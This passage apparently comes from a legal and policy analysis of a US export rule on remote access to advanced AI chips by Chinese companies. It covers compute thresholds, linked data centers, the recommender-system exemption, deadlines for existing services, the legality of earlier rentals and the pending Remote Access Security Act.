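BIS also measures capacity differently under the two controls. For a supercomputer, it counts the whole machine's capacity within a limited space in a D:5 country, while under section 744.24 it counts the capacity available to companies from those countries, wherever the machine is. A data center in Norway with 100,000 H100s stays below the section 744.24 threshold if Chinese companies can use only 500 of them. Spreading the racks over more space does not reduce the capacity counted under that section.

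Splitting the capacity among several buildings may not keep a provider under the threshold either. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies have a combined total processing performance of 15.8 million, though each alone would be under the threshold. A digital link can be enough to join sites that the supercomputer definition would treat as separate because of the distance between them. Large cloud companies commonly copy data and shift work among their sites, so they may have to count a whole region's capacity together.

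It is less clear whether a provider must count all its customers' chips together. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to access for "an entity" from a restricted country and in others to "companies". If a provider has 100 Chinese customers with eight H100s each, none comes near the threshold, but their combined 800 chips exceed it. The question hardly matters for a developer that rents a whole cluster, but it could determine whether a public cloud with many small Chinese customers needs a license for every new server. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for public comments.

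### New customers and existing services

A data center may buy chips without planning to serve Chinese customers, then take on such customers later. Earlier controls barely covered this case because the seller had no relevant knowledge when it shipped the chips. BIS now requires a license when the data center starts providing access above the threshold. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain the license, even if that party had no part in the original sale.

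For example, a Malaysian company that bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 would need a license before renting 1,000 of them to its first Chinese customer in 2027. It would need one even if it employed no Americans, because the control applies to the chips.

BIS can do this because an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use, and it now treats the new service as such a change. This is the boldest step in the rule, and it fits poorly with BIS's 2023 answer on repairs, which depended on possession and control. However, the definition lists a change of end use separately from a change of end user, which supports the argument that the chips need not change hands. BIS had not applied the definition this way to ordinary rentals before.

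BIS treats existing services differently. A data center that provided access above the threshold before the rule's publication must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so meeting the deadline depends on how quickly BIS handles the application. BIS also allowed 30 days for certain shipments already on their way.

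The penalty is unusual because BIS threatens the provider's future supply of chips, rather than threatening to treat the continued service as a violation in itself. That may be because a provider that carries on as before has neither moved an item nor changed its use. The threat may not deter a company with a five-year contract and no plans to expand.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It reasoned that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other AI systems. The Shanghai video company's provider would therefore need no license to rent it 8,000 H100s for training a recommendation model, although the cluster is more than ten times the threshold.

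The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it requires the provider to know what the customer is doing, which the chip count did not. If the video company moved 1,000 of its H100s to training a chatbot, that work alone would exceed 12 million, but the provider would still see the same customer using the same chips. A provider that cannot inspect workloads would have to rely on the customer's written promise.

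The boundary may also be hard to draw because companies increasingly use large language models within recommendation systems, for instance to describe videos or predict what a user will want next. ByteDance develops both, so it has legitimate uses on both sides of the boundary.

### Chips in China, in third countries and in the United States

Section 744.24 adds least in arrangement A, where the chips are in China, because a company already needed a license to ship them there. BIS says the control covers data centers "wherever located", so a new shipment of H200s to a large Chinese cloud company would need a license under this section too, but the January conditions would still be the main constraint. Read literally, the 90-day deadline also covers Chinese data centers that run older A100s for Chinese customers, but a threat of future restrictions matters little to operators that could not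 expect licenses anyway.

BIS was targeting Arrangement B, in which the chips are in a third country. The provider's nationality and staff no longer matter, and the seller, the provider and any later owner can each need a license. In Malaysia or Indonesia, a provider without an American parent faces a second requirement, because a shipment there needs a license even if every customer is local. An American provider can use the exemption from this second requirement but is not exempt from section 744.24.

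Arrangement C remains outside the control, despite the words "wherever located". The license requirement applies to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Delivering a chip from a Texas warehouse to a Virginia data center is none of these, since an in-country transfer occurs within a foreign country. Bringing a chip from Taiwan to Virginia is an import. The provider can then rent the chip to a company in Shanghai, and that new use is not a transfer either. BIS's summary refers to "overseas" data centers, which fits this reading.

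An American site could still affect whether exports to a linked foreign site need a license. Suppose an American company rents 700 H100s in Virginia and 100 in Singapore to the same Chinese developer, and runs both sites as a unified whole that exceeds the threshold. If BIS counts the Virginia chips, the company would need a license to send more servers to Singapore, though not to install more in Virginia.

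The result gives Chinese companies a reason to move their rentals to the United States. That may improve security, because American authorities can inspect the data centers and order their owners to produce records. But a customer can still train a model in a US data center and download it, just as it could from one in Malaysia, so BIS has not prevented the use it says it is worried about.

### The documented rentals under the new rule

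A sale like the one for INF Tech would now need a license on two grounds. First, Indosat's 32 racks have a combined TPP of about 92 million, more than seven times the threshold, and the seller knew that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use them. Second, Indonesia is one of the five added countries. If INF Tech is still using the racks already in Jakarta, Indosat has until 17 February to obtain a license for them.

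Tencent's Japanese provider faces the same deadline. Its 15,000 B200s come to at least 45 times the threshold. Japan is not among the five countries, so the provider can keep buying chips for other customers without a license, as long as those chips go to a data center not linked to Tencent's.

How the rules apply to ByteDance depends on where it rents chips and what it uses them for. Section 744.24 does not cover the chips it rents from Oracle in the United States. A cluster in Johor would need a license if more than 12 million TPP of its capacity were used for anything other than recommendation. If ByteDance had bought the chips itself, the older requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers would have applied.

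Shenzhen University's purchase, enough for perhaps eight H100s, was far too small to reach the threshold by itself. USTC's 4,000 A100s have a combined total processing performance of about 20 million, so a supplier that kept them in a third country would now exceed the threshold. The control does not apply if the chips are in the United States.

Megaspeed's alleged shipments to China needed a license before the rule and still do. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the company as providing computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Under the rule, such a cloud business could now need a license even if its chips never left those data centers.

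### Were the earlier deployments lawful?

In the November rule, BIS also took positions on the legal status of data centers that had served Chinese companies before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls these positions "significant but contestable" and advises companies to reassess their enforcement risk and consider raising concerns with BIS. The firm adds that since May 2025 it had been unclear which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that restated earlier guidance were still valid.

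In its alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley interprets the earlier law in the providers' favor, relying on BIS's letters of 2009 and 2014. Wiley says the new rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

BIS's best textual argument against some earlier deployments would rest on the word "for", which might cover a cluster bought to serve one Chinese tenant. BIS used the word again in its May 2026 guidance. In November it described section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", which is consistent with the view that companies should have expected the restriction.

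The 2023 text itself, however, suggests that BIS did not mean to cover a Chinese company that rented chips from someone else. BIS's example of a covered recipient was "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" located in another country, meaning a Chinese company that receives chips and rents them out. If BIS had meant to cover Chinese renters too, this would have been the natural place to mention them. BIS's November press release supports the same reading. There, BIS wrote of "further aligning" protections on remote access with existing controls on physical shipments, which suggests that the two had not matched before.

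The deadline for existing services is ambiguous evidence of whether BIS thinks their providers have been breaking the law. BIS offers the providers a way to continue and threatens only their future supply, which would be a strangely mild response to years of violations. But an agency can also be lenient toward conduct it considers unlawful, especially when thousands of customers depend on it.

Wiley's reading seems right for an ordinary rental in which an independent provider bought the chips for its own business and then found Chinese customers. It is less clearly right when a seller secured the Chinese customer first, as Aivres reportedly did with INF Tech. Some deployments could also have been unlawful for other reasons, such as a false statement about who owned the data center.

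The answer matters to lenders and resellers because anyone who knowingly finances or resells unlawfully exported chips may commit a separate violation. BIS's May assurance to "bona fide" data center operators also applied only "until further notice", so a bank lending against a cluster in Johor would want to know whether the November rule counted as that notice.

### Early criticism and doubts about enforcement

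Much of the early criticism concerned who had written the rule. BIS's press release said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days earlier that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to protect relations with China.

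Other agencies drafted the rule. This does not affect whether it is binding, but it could affect how well it works, because BIS's staff will have to interpret terms such as "linked data centers" and decide license applications under it.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raised doubts about the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and BIS's capacity to enforce the rule. The doubt about capacity is the most serious because, to find a violation, BIS needs to learn who is using chips in a privately owned building abroad, how many chips that user can access and whether the work is exempt. The Megaspeed investigation is unfinished even though it concerns whether the chips are there, which is easier to check.

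BIS can apply pressure in other ways besides inspections. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system or Entity List designations. This would give Malaysia's government, for example, its own reason to supervise data centers. Private companies may also enforce the rule more strictly than BIS does, as some sellers reportedly did by refusing chips to any cloud company with Chinese customers. Such refusals would reduce rentals even without prosecutions, but they would also cut off customers that the rule deliberately left alone, including those below the threshold.

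### The Remote Access Security Act

Section 744.24 restricts remote access only by controlling the supply or transfer of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025 and told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, giving China "a real tool to sidestep" them.

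The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, when ABC News described the bill only as having passed the House. Senators were considering other chip bills. One would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced chips to China, and another would have the Commerce Department track chips to detect diversion. A third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on supplies to Chinese chipmakers. If the House bill has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

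The most important new power would be over data centers in the United States. BIS could require Oracle to get a license before renting chips in Texas to ByteDance. Section 744.24 does not allow this because nobody exports or transfers anything in such a rental. BIS could also directly regulate existing services abroad, so a provider that continued without a license after the deadline would violate the law rather than just risk its future supply.

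The act would also give a firmer legal basis to the November rule's boldest step, the provision on later changes of use. A provider challenging BIS today could argue that taking on a new customer is not a transfer, and that the House would not have voted to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. These arguments have some force against that provision but are weak against the rest of section 744.24, because requiring a license to ship a chip to a data center is an ordinary end-use control.

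The bill would not itself forbid any rental. BIS would still have to write a rule specifying which chips, customers and amounts of computing power needed a license, and it would face the same disputes over thresholds and exemptions. BIS would also still need a way to find out who is using an account in Kuala Lumpur.
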